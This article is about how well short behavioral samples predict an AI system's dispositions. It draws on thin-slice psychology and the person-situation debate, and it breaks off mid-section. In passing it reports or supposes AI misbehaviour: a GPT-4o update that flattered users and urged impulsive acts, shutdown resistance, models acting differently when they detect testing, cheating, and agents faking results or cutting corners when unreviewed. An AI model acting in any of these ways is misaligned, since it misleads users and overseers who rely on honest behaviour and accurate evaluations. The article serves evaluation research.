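# How well short behavioral samples predict an AI system's broader dispositions

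## What it means to predict a disposition from a sample

Behavioral testing of an AI system means giving the system inputs, recording what it does, and judging from these records, called a *behavioral sample*, how it will act in use. The sample is always a tiny part of the behavior that matters, since a popular chatbot holds millions of conversations and some systems now work for hours or days without a person watching. Psychologists, who face a similar problem when they judge someone from a short video, supplied some of the vocabulary.

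Suppose testers read 300 short conversations with a new chatbot, find it flattering the user in 14 of them, and must decide whether to release it. OpenAI faced a similar decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the prepared tests generally looked good and a small trial with real users went well, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. None of the tests that OpenAI used for release decisions tracked *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

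A *language model*, the kind of program behind such chatbots, takes in text and continues it. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same *prompt* (the text a user or tester sends) can therefore produce different outputs, since one different word early on can lead to a different answer. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. A *transcript* is the record of an exchange, and an agent's transcript includes actions as well as words. *Context* is everything the model has received before it responds, including instructions, tools and earlier turns.

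### Dispositions and deployment rates

A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) generalizes from such cases that nothing an object actually does is necessary for it to have its dispositions. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile even though it would survive being struck, so "fragile" can't mean "would break if struck". That definition also can't account for one thing being more fragile than another, because "it would break if struck" is either true or false.

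Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, proposed a definition that allows for degrees. An object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of fully specific dropping cases, each with its own height, angle and surface. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, discusses their example of a sturdy concrete block that isn't fragile, even though it would shatter if it landed on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and force.

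When testers search for a prompt that makes an AI system behave badly and find one, the result may not show how the system generally behaves. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that resists shutdown in a scenario designed to elicit resistance. The model may have a general tendency toward self-preservation, or the testers may have found an unrepresentative weakness and could have steered the model into almost any behavior with enough effort.

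Vetter adds a complication with the example of a plate that has a 99% chance of breaking every time it falls, whatever the details of the fall. The plate is surely fragile, even though no single fall is certain to break it. A language model is similar because its output varies even when the context does not, so the definition needs a probability for each context. From here on, *disposition* means the probability that a system acts in a given way in each context, including the history that led up to it, whether or not that context ever occurs. Many AI researchers say *propensity* instead. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish propensity, which is what a system tends to do, from capability, which is what it can do.

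The *deployment rate* is the average of those probabilities over the contexts that occur in real use. Write p(x) for the probability of the behavior in context x, and w(x) for the share of use that context x makes up. Then:

deployment rate = the sum, over all contexts x, of w(x) × p(x)

Critics of Manley and Wasserman object that nobody has a principled way to weight infinitely many possible cases. For a deployed chatbot, how often each case occurs in its traffic determines the weights. But those frequencies depend on what users send, so they can change while the model stays the same.

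### The same model at 4.8% and at 16%

Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 2% of chats about coding and 30% of chats about grief. The testers' sample is 90% coding and 10% grief, but chats in deployment are split evenly between the two.

- Sample: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%
- Deployment: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

The rate has more than tripled, although the model has not changed. In a sample of 300, the testers would expect about five flattering replies among the 270 coding chats and nine among the 30 grief chats, which accounts for the 14 they found. They could estimate the rate for any mix of users if they kept separate counts for the two topics. With only the total, they could not tell this chatbot from one that flatters in 4.8% of chats on every subject, whose rate would stay at 4.8% after release. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues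 (2026) make the same criticism of much current practice, that a single summary score depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark, the fixed set of test items that produced it.

The numbers in the example are invented, but real differences between topics are similar in size. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The mix of topics also changes over time. OpenAI wrote after its 2025 withdrawal that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier.

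### Ranking, rate and single case

People use behavioral samples for at least three purposes: to rank models, to estimate how often one model misbehaves, and to predict what a model will do in a particular conversation. A sample that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another.

Even when a sample gives a wrong estimate of how often models do something, it often still ranks them correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews a case in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, by following the original procedure for collecting pictures. The models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Someone could therefore have used the old scores to choose the best model, but not to forecast its error rate on the new pictures.

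The order held because the new pictures hurt all the models in much the same way. That need not happen. Put a second chatbot beside the first, one that flatters more often in coding chats and much less often in grief chats:

| | Coding chats | Grief chats | Sample (90/10) | Deployment (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% |
| Chatbot B | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |

A looks better in the sample, but in deployment it flatters twice as often as B. Large changes in ranking also occur in practice. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared language models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on practical tasks that such tests might help predict. Models typically moved by six or seven places. This is compatible with the finding about web pictures, because a common-sense quiz differs from a different task much more than one set of web pictures differs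 from another. How well a ranking carries over depends on how differently the change affects the models.

Predicting whether a behavior will become more or less common is easier than predicting its rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a newer model write the next reply. Among behaviors whose frequency later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts in the same categories. But its forecast for one form of cheating by GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2.

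Predicting a single case is a different problem from estimating a rate. Even if chatbot A is known for certain to flatter in 30% of grief chats, the best prediction for the next one is "no flattery", which will be wrong three times in ten. More transcripts of other people's chats will not improve that prediction, but knowing more about this particular chat might. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model from an *instance*, which is the model together with the text now in its context. The researchers let models reason about a problem, saved many different stretches of reasoning, and asked the same 16 questions after each one, three about a probability and 13 about a decision. An instance's answers to some questions generally improved predictions of its other answers, sometimes substantially.

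A tester can also run one prompt a thousand times and count how often the behavior appears. This count estimates the chance that the prompt produces the behavior, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the prompt's *elicitation probability*. If that probability is close to 0 or 1, the tester can confidently predict the next run of that prompt, but still doesn't know how often users will send similar prompts.

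### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists who study *thin slices*, excerpts of behavior that usually last under five minutes, judge an excerpt in two standard ways, which Murphy and Hall (2021) define in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*. *Slice-whole validity* is how closely behavior in the excerpt matches the same behavior measured over the whole interaction. *Predictive validity* is how well behavior in the excerpt predicts something else, such as how likeable observers find the person. In Murphy and Hall's made-up example, the time a person spends looking at a partner correlates with likeability at 0.30 when measured over five minutes and at 0.26 when measured over only one of those minutes. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the researcher needs.

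Comparing a chatbot's flattery in the first five turns of a conversation with its flattery over all fifty turns tests slice-whole validity. For the release decision, the testers need predictive validity, because the 300 transcripts are separate behavior, recorded before deployment and under other conditions. Good evidence that short excerpts represent long conversations would not show that these transcripts predict behavior in deployment.

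Psychologists usually report both kinds of validity as correlations across people. Murphy and Hall state that these correlations concern rank, not average level. They measure whether someone who smiles more than others in one minute also smiles more than others in the remaining minutes. Suppose five chatbots each flatter exactly three times as often in deployment as in testing. The correlation between test and deployment is then 1.0, but all five estimated rates are too low by a factor of three. A high validity figure is therefore evidence that the systems are ranked correctly, but it may be little evidence of how often each one shows the behavior.

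### Five sources of error

The rate testers measure in a sample can differ from the rate in deployment for five reasons: there are too few transcripts, graders make mistakes, the test contexts are unrepresentative, earlier turns affect the system's behavior, or the system detects that it is being tested. Collecting more transcripts in the same way reliably reduces only the error from having too few.

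Sampling error can be large in small samples. If a behavior appears in 14 of 300 cases, its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, even if the sample is otherwise ideal. Small samples are even less informative about rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of containing even one example, while a million conversations will contain about a hundred. Jones and colleagues warn that a model can therefore look safe in a small trial and fail at the scale of deployment.

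Grading mistakes behave differently. A *grader*, the person or model that decides whether a transcript shows the behavior, has a *sensitivity* (the share of real cases it catches) and a *specificity* (the share of innocent transcripts it clears). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how the two combine:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

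If the true rate is 4.8%, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will report about 9.1%, and more than half of the transcripts it flags will be false positives. A larger sample makes the 9.1% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label some of the transcripts, estimating the two error rates from those labels, and solving the formula for the true rate. Fiedler shows that this correction can mislead testers who compare two models but estimate the grader's errors on only one of them. On a set of biology questions, where the graders were much less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's, a correction of this kind led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

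Unrepresentative contexts caused the whole gap between 4.8% and 16%, so 30,000 transcripts with the same 90/10 mix would still give 4.8%. For this reason, Williams and colleagues started from a representative sample of real conversations. This turns much of the coverage problem back into a sample-size problem, although someone still has to notice the bad behavior in the transcripts, and next month's users may differ from last month's.

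Many tests consist of one question and one answer, so the effects of earlier turns are easy to miss. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back against the chatbot, and in 9% of those without pushback. Some of that gap may come from subject matter, since people push back most often in conversations about relationships, where sycophancy is more common anyway. But if pushback itself has an effect, no sample of opening replies can reveal it, however large.

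A model may recognize a test from signs that it is being evaluated, and behave differently as a result. More transcripts from the same tests then give a more precise measurement of how the model behaves when it recognizes a test, but they don't reduce the difference between that behavior and its behavior with real users.

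## How accurate people are from a few seconds of behavior

Psychologists have spent decades checking the opinions people form of strangers within moments against facts they could not have known, such as whether the stranger was lying. These impressions are fairly accurate for some qualities and poor for others. In almost all of this research, people watch or listen to other people, so whether it applies to AI transcripts depends on why the accurate judgments succeed.

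### Thirty-eight results from under five minutes

*Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) is a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many separate experiments. It included only studies whose judges saw each person for no more than 300 seconds in total, a limit that Ambady and Rosenthal admit was rather arbitrary. The limit covered all clips of a person together, so a study that used sixty ten-second clips of one person was excluded.

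Each study also had to compare the judges' ratings with something outside the clip, either a fact, such as whether the person was lying, or an expert's assessment, such as a supervisor's rating of a therapist. People's descriptions of themselves did not count. Forty-four studies qualified, but some had used the same people, so they yielded 38 independent results. Sixteen concerned lie detection, and the others ranged from spotting depression to identifying biased teachers.

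The average correlation between judgment and outcome was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Squaring 0.39 shows that about 15% of the variation in one measure goes along with variation in the other. If half of a group of teachers are biased and viewers label half of the group as biased, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 70% of the labels are right, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Ambady and Rosenthal compare the 70% with 30%, but 30% is the share of wrong labels. For lie detection alone, the average correlation was 0.31, or about 65% right.

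All 38 results were positive, ranging from 0.10 to 0.87. The average was 0.39 but the median was only 0.30, because some very high results pulled the average up. Rosenthal or his former students had worked on 21 of the 38, but the results from other laboratories also averaged 0.39.

The finding that made the paper famous concerns length:

| Total time watched | Number of results | Average correlation |
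|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 7 | 0.33 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 7 | 0.44 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 16 | 0.39 |
| 2 to 3 minutes | 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 to 4 minutes | 3 | 0.39 |
| 4 to 5 minutes | 4 | 0.45 |

Accuracy did not rise significantly with clip length, and clips under half a minute did about as well as those of four or five minutes. This evidence is limited, because comparing seven results with four could miss a real difference between 0.33 and 0.45. Murphy and Hall add that the analysis compared different studies, so the effect of length can't be separated from other differences between them. For example, researchers who used very short clips may have picked qualities that are easy to see.

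Ambady and Rosenthal also looked at older research in which assessors had much more information. Predictions from tests, interviews and staged exercises correlated at 0.26 with the job performance of officers in the Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence agency. Predictions from tests and interviews correlated at 0.31 with supervisors' opinions of trainee psychiatrists. Judgments from a few minutes of video were therefore about as accurate as those from much longer assessments, partly because the longer assessments were not very accurate.

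### Silent clips of teachers

In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) took three silent ten-second clips from videotapes of each of 13 graduate students teaching university classes, one from near the start of the class, one from the middle and one from near the end. Nine undergraduates rated the teacher in each clip on 15 qualities, such as warmth, confidence and enthusiasm. The combined rating correlated at 0.76 with the evaluations that the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester. Adjusting for the teachers' attractiveness, which two other people had rated from a still picture, lowered the correlation only to 0.74.

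They repeated the experiment with 13 high school teachers, using the principal's rating as the outcome. New raters then watched clips cut down to five and two seconds, again three per teacher:

| Length of each clip | University teachers | High school teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 5 seconds | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 2 seconds | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The high school correlations fall steadily as the clips get shorter, while the university correlations drop and then recover. None of the differences between clip lengths is statistically significant, but with 13 teachers in each group, only a very large difference would have been. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.76 among 13 people runs from about 0.36 to 0.92.

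The 0.76 correlation also uses the average of nine raters' scores. That average had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, while a single rater's overall score had a reliability of only 0.36. These figures imply that a typical rater alone would have reached a correlation of about 0.5. A tester who skims an AI system's transcripts alone is in the same position as that single rater.

Student evaluations are themselves impressions, and students may like a confident, lively manner for the same reasons that strangers watching a silent clip do. Ambady and Rosenthal cite research showing that students learn more from teachers they rate highly, but did not measure learning themselves. Their result shows that brief impressions predict impressions formed over a longer time, which is a narrower claim than saying they predict what a person will do.

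### Which behaviors an excerpt represents

The teacher experiments tested predictive validity. Testing slice-whole validity is slow because researchers have to score the whole recording as well as the excerpt. Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability and validity of nonverbal thin slices in social interactions*, did this for students getting acquainted, mock job interviews and real job interviews. For conversations between medical students and actors playing patients, they scored only three separate minutes. They measured up to six behaviors in slices of 30 or 60 seconds and correlated each slice with the rest of the scored material, because including the slice in the total would have inflated the correlation.

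Gaze was the most predictable behavior from a single slice, which correlated on average at about 0.7 or more with the rest in every setting where the researchers measured it. Correlations for smiles and nods were lower but generally above 0.5. Those for speaking time were often below 0.5, and those for gestures and self-touching varied a lot between settings. Among the medical students, self-touching in the first minute correlated at 0.08 with later self-touching. The researchers suggest that gaze is more of a personal habit, while how long someone speaks depends heavily on the other person.

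How often an AI system shows some behaviors in a short excerpt depends partly on the user. For example, a chatbot can back down only when a user pushes. Murphy, Hall and colleagues also studied frequent behaviors (in one setting, people smiled about 15 times in five minutes). They warn that rarer behaviors need longer observation, and many of the behaviors that AI testers worry about most are rare.

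Coders can score a behavior such as smiling by counting each instance, timing it, or rating how much it occurred on a scale from 1 to 9. In *How Long?*, Murphy, Ruben and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on two- and three-minute slices from five earlier studies. Average correlations between methods ranged from 0.58, for counting nods and rating them, to 0.82. The one weak result was 0.30, for nods among people who gave a talk to a virtual audience while wearing face masks. Researchers can therefore usually pick the method that takes less work. The same may be true of counting flattering sentences in a transcript and rating its overall flattery, though someone would have to check. Agreement between two ways of scoring an excerpt does not show that the excerpt resembles the rest of the conversation.

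The best evidence on length comes from studies that cut the same recordings to different lengths. Murphy and Hall review these and find mixed results. Across five studies with 33 different outcomes, one-minute slices predicted somewhat worse than the full five minutes, and two-minute slices predicted nearly as well. For mothers playing with their deaf children, three-minute slices would have led the researchers to different conclusions than the full 18 minutes did. In a study of criminal offenders, viewers judged psychopathy best, by one measure, from the shortest clips. Nearly all the participants in this literature were white Europeans or Americans, and most were young.

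### Traits that show quickly and traits that do not

In one experiment, reported in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, Carney, Colvin and Hall varied the trait being judged and the length and position of the clip. They filmed pairs of students chatting for five minutes and chose 30 of the students as targets. They showed 334 judges clips lasting from five seconds to the full five minutes. The researchers compared personality judgments with combined reports from the targets, their peers and their parents, intelligence judgments with a test score, and mood judgments with trained coders' descriptions of the video.

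After five seconds, judges did moderately well on extraversion, conscientiousness, intelligence and negative mood, but positive mood took 20 seconds. Agreeableness, roughly how kind and cooperative someone is, was the hardest to judge, and accuracy stayed at or below 0.15 until clips reached a minute. Across all eight qualities, accuracy rose with clip length, but going from one minute to five did not improve it significantly. These accuracy figures are correlations for individual judges, not group averages, and were modest, averaging 0.26 for women and 0.22 for men.

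Two of the qualities that showed most quickly in the later experiment were ones that Ambady and Rosenthal had expected to be harder to judge from brief clips. They had expected clips to reveal visible, emotional and social qualities, such as warmth and dominance, better than conscientiousness, intelligence and persistence. Intuition is evidently a poor guide to which traits a short sample will reveal. The low score for agreeableness is discouraging for AI testing, because whether someone is considerate or merely polite is close to what testers want to know about a model.

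For six of the eight qualities, clips from the first minute also gave less accurate judgments than later ones, and the third minute was best overall. This difference mostly disappeared when clips lasted a full minute. Carney and colleagues suggest that strangers start out nervous and act more like themselves once they settle in. Murphy, Hall and colleagues measured behavior directly and found a similar pattern. Averaged over behaviors, the opening slice was least representative of the rest in three of their four settings. They mention the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people open conversations by following a script.

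A chatbot's first replies can be formulaic, not from nervousness but because openings resemble one another more than later turns do. A test made up of single questions and answers samples only openings.

### Words without a face or a voice

Most thin-slice research uses video, but the small amount of work on text is especially relevant to AI. In the 1992 meta-analysis, the six results from judges who only read transcripts averaged 0.29, compared with 0.40 for judges who saw only the face and 0.26 for those who heard only the tone of voice. None of these differences was significant. Judges may therefore lose less accuracy than expected when they can't see the face or hear the voice.

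Murphy and Hall know of one study that tested how much text a reader needs. The researchers divided college students' two-page personal stories into fifths and asked readers to judge the writers' personalities. Readers judged extraversion, agreeableness and openness to experience more accurately from longer portions. They judged neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, more accurately from every shorter portion than from the complete story, because the last fifth did not help.

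Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Audience Engagement*, used language models as the judges. They transcribed 128 science talks of eight to twelve minutes each and had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash 1.5, rate the quality of each talk from its opening portion and again from the whole text. They used five different wordings of the instructions for each model. The average correlations between the two ratings were:

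| Portion of the transcript | Correlation with the rating of the full talk |
|---|---|
| First 1% (about 15 words) | 0.19 |
| First 5% | 0.44 |
| First 10% | 0.61 |
| First 50% | 0.70 |
| First 75% | 0.72 |

Most of the gain came in the first tenth of a talk. At 1%, the result ranged from 0.00 to 0.33 depending on the instructions and the model. Even after three quarters of a talk, a model's rating matched its own rating of the full text at only 0.72. Either the endings changed a lot of ratings or the ratings were noisy. If they were noisy, the early slices came closer to the attainable maximum than they appear to.

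This is a weak test of accuracy, though, because it compares each model's rating of an excerpt with the same model's rating of a text that contained the excerpt. A model that gives higher ratings to long words would do so both times, which would raise the correlation even if its ratings were poor measures of the talk's quality. Schmälzle and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.69 between human and model ratings, but for only 24 talks, and the people read just the first fifth of each. Nobody checked whether ratings based on 15 or 60 words predict what an audience thinks of a whole talk.

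### Four conditions for an accurate judgment

The psychologist David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model offers an explanation of why some brief judgments succeed. According to Funder, a judge can get a trait right only if four conditions hold:

- **Relevance:** the trait affects behavior.
- **Availability:** the behavior occurs where the judge can observe it.
- **Detection:** the judge notices it.
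- **Utilization:** the judge draws the right conclusion from it.

The judgment fails unless all four are met, and extraversion meets them easily. Carney and colleagues cite an earlier catalog of behaviors in which extraversion had more valid, visible cues than any of the other four main personality traits. Talkative, energetic people show their extraversion in almost any conversation, and most viewers know what it looks like.

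Relevance is the hardest condition for an AI transcript to meet. Developers train chatbots to be courteous and helpful in nearly every conversation. If every model is warm to every user, testers can't use warmth to tell a model that will fake a test result when it gets stuck from one that won't. Where manner does vary, it may reflect the developer's choice of tone and have little to do with how the model acts when it has tools and a difficult task. Before using manner as evidence, testers would have to show, across many models, that it correlates with the behavior they care about. A pleasant manner probably does predict how much users will enjoy a chatbot, much as it predicted teachers' evaluations, but that is of little use for judging safety. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, for example, did well in its small trial with users.

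Availability depends on the situations testers set up. Murphy and Hall describe research on preschool children in which how reliably observers judged personality depended on the task, such as unwrapping an empty box or telling a story. Some tasks probably gave the children little room to show how they differed. Similarly, a model without access to files cannot delete any, and a hundred polite answers about cooking don't show what it would do with that access. Unlike a silent clip, though, a transcript preserves every word of the model's replies.

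Detection is easier with transcripts than with video because a reader can reread or search the text, or ask a second reader. A program can also scan millions of conversations, although automated graders make errors too. But a reader who doesn't know the subject will miss a false claim about drug doses or a deliberate flaw in a long piece of code, however many times they read it.

Utilization is a problem because people learned to interpret behavior by observing other people. Someone who solves difficult physics problems can almost certainly do arithmetic, and someone who writes with care has usually checked the facts. Neither pattern necessarily holds for a language model, and researchers have measured what happens when people assume that such patterns do.

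### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what they call the *human generalization function*: how seeing a model answer one question changes a person's belief about whether it can answer another. This matters because people decide what to use a model for. In the formula for the deployment rate, the weights w(x) describe which situations occur in use. Vafa and colleagues let these weights depend on the model itself, since users give it the tasks they believe it can do:

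performance in use = the sum, over all questions x, of h(x | f) × t(x, f)

Here h(x | f) is the share of people's use of model f that goes to question x, and t(x, f) is 1 if f answers x correctly and 0 otherwise.

A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. In one of their examples, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. Users of the first model see its limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. Users of the second see it handle advanced calculus and trust it with all mathematics. If they ask equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it gets a third of them wrong, even though it can answer everything the first model can.

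To find out how people generalize, the researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would, and collected 18,972 examples. A program could partly predict the revisions from the text of the questions, so people were following a pattern.

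Vafa and colleagues compared that pattern with what various models could do. Larger models matched people's expectations better than smaller ones when mistakes did little harm, but worse when mistakes did serious harm. After short interactions, people became overconfident about the most capable models, such as GPT-4, and would have used them for questions that the models got wrong. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and users have had more time to learn where such systems fail, so the size of the effect in 2024 is weak evidence of its size now.

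The survey was about ability, and judgments about disposition may be harder to correct. A user who overestimates a model's calculus can check its next answer. A tester generalizes in a similar way when they read ten honest transcripts and conclude that the model will also be honest about its own mistakes during a long unsupervised task, but they may never see a case that proves them wrong.

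## Single acts, averaged acts and consistency across situations

Even an accurate reading of a short excerpt is of little use if the person acts differently elsewhere. For much of the twentieth century, personality psychologists argued about how well behavior in one situation predicts behavior in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains the philosopher John Doris's distinction between stability and consistency, which people often confuse. A trait is *stable* if it appears repeatedly in similar situations, and *consistent* if it appears across different ones. Someone who always eats moderately in restaurants has a stable habit. To be consistently temperate, they would also have to eat moderately at home and drink moderately at parties.

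### Honest on one test, dishonest on the next

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one type of test, they secretly recorded the children's exam answers, then handed the papers back with an answer key so that the children could mark their own work. Any altered answer revealed cheating. Other tests used games, athletic contests and homework. They reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that honesty in one situation was only weakly related to honesty in another, with a typical correlation of about 0.20. If half of the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.20 means that 60% of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 50% if there were no relation.

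Theodore Newcomb found even less consistency a year later. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes how he collected daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much of the time each boy talked at the table. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14. Newcomb was shocked, and eventually left the study of personality for social psychology.

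Walter Mischel reviewed forty years of such results in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). The correlations between behavior in different situations were consistently no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Mischel concluded that psychologists had wrongly assumed that a person high in some trait would rank high on it in every situation. Many readers took the book as an attack on the idea of personality, and a long debate followed over whether the person or the situation matters more. Mischel complained in 1973 that people had misread the book as claiming that individuals show no consistency at all.

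### What averaging does

In his 1979 reply, subtitled "On predicting most of the people much of the time", Seymour Epstein accepted that single acts are hard to predict. He argued that psychologists should average a person's behavior over many occasions, and showed for several kinds of response that the averages became more reliable as they covered more occasions.

The *Spearman-Brown formula*, which is decades older than this dispute, gives the size of the effect. If single acts correlate at r, then the average of k acts has this reliability:

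reliability = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here is the correlation between that average and a second average of k other acts by the same people. The formula follows from treating each act as the sum of the person's general level, which is the same every time, and everything peculiar to the occasion. If single acts correlate at r, the general level accounts for a share r of the variance and the peculiarities for the other 1 − r. Averaging k acts leaves the general level unchanged and, if the peculiarities are independent of one another, divides their variance by k. The general level's share of the variance is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which is the formula rearranged.

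If single acts correlate at 0.20, the average of 25 acts has a reliability of 5 / 5.8, or about 0.86. Even at Newcomb's correlation of 0.14, a boy's average over all 21 situations would have a reliability of about 0.77. The low correlations that alarmed psychologists were therefore compatible with large, measurable differences between people.

Later studies of daily life support this. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, analyzed reports from 42 people on 3,512 occasions, or about 84 each. Single responses were rarely consistent, but averages were stable over time and consistent across situations. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, describes studies in which people rated how extraverted, agreeable or conscientious they were being, on a scale from 1 to 7, several times a day for a few weeks. The typical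 person's ratings varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from each other. Yet people's averages for two different weeks correlated at about 0.9.

Fleeson concluded that both sides of the dispute had been right, and that a trait is best thought of as a *distribution of states*. Nearly everyone acts in a wide range of ways, but each person's range has its own center, which hardly changes. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how both findings can be true. If people made five reports a day, their weekly averages of 35 reports would correlate at 0.9 even if single reports correlated at only about 0.2.

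However, most people have the same job, home and friends in both weeks, so a correlation of 0.9 between weeks is mainly evidence that behavior is stable when circumstances stay the same. It does not show that people's averages would rank in the same order if they all changed jobs. Likewise, an AI system's average over one month of use may predict the next month well but poorly predict behavior in a new product built on the same model.

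### The next single act

Averaging has much less effect on predictions of the next act, because that act brings its own peculiarities. Under the same assumptions as before, the correlation between an average of k acts and one new act is r divided by the square root of r + (1 − r)/k. For r = 0.20:

| Acts averaged | Correlation with another such average | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
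| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Even knowing someone's general level perfectly would explain only 20% of the variation in single acts. Using 100 acts instead of 25 barely helps.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the prediction. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, argues that people who call someone friendly or conscientious usually mean how that person acts over time, which is what they need to know when choosing a roommate or an employee. Long-run behavior is also what matters for a chatbot's flattery, where the harm builds up over many conversations, but not for an agent that might delete a company's records, where one deletion can do most of the damage.

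### Stable patterns of inconsistency

Epstein's method averages out the differences in a person's behavior between situations as noise. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued that some of these differences are among the most characteristic things about a person. They called the pattern an *if-then signature*: if the person is in situation A, they do X, but if they are in situation B, they do Y.

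Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13 with behavior problems. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behavior in five types of situation: another child teased or provoked them, another child approached them in a friendly way, an adult praised them, an adult warned them, or an adult gave them a time out. The researchers scored each child relative to the others in the same situation, to remove general differences between situations, such as teasing provoking more aggression than praise. Then they drew two separate sets of encounters for each child and checked whether the child's pattern across the five situations was the same in both.

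If the remaining variation were only noise, the average correlation between the two patterns would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. Child 9 was far more aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive after friendly approaches and not especially aggressive after warnings. The patterns of verbal aggression and compliance were about as stable when only the three unpleasant situations were compared, so they reflected more than a difference between pleasant and unpleasant treatment.

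These correlations are moderate, and each child's pattern has only five points, so many individual signatures must have been quite unclear. Child 9's two patterns correlated at 0.89, far above the average. Still, the results show that averaging discards some information that would have helped predict a child's behavior.

People may also be thinking of their signatures when they describe themselves as consistent. Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed observations of 63 college students' conscientiousness in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Students who thought of themselves as consistent behaved no more consistently from one situation to another than other students did. But their patterns repeated with a correlation of nearly 0.5, while the other students' patterns hardly repeated.

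### The same average with a different disposition

Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive toward people over whom they have power and friendly toward people who have power over them. The other does the opposite. Suppose that each loses their temper in 10% of meetings, and that half of these meetings are with subordinates and half with bosses:

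| | With subordinates | With bosses | Average now | Average after promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 18% | 2% | 10% | 16.4% |
| Second person | 2% | 18% | 10% | 3.6% |

In the last column, both have been promoted to a job where nine meetings in ten are with subordinates. Their averages were identical before the promotion, and averaging over a thousand more meetings in the old job would not have revealed that their dispositions differed. Two AI agents could differ in the same way if one cuts corners mostly when a person will review the work and the other mostly when nobody will. A company that tested both agents half with review and half without could find equal averages, then give them jobs that nobody reviews, where the second agent would cut corners more often.

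Testers who keep separate counts for each situation, as with the coding and grief chats, still need to know how many situations to include and how often to repeat each one.

### Dividing the variance among its sources

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores according to where it comes from. Suppose testers put several AI systems through the same situations and run each situation several times. The variance then has four parts:

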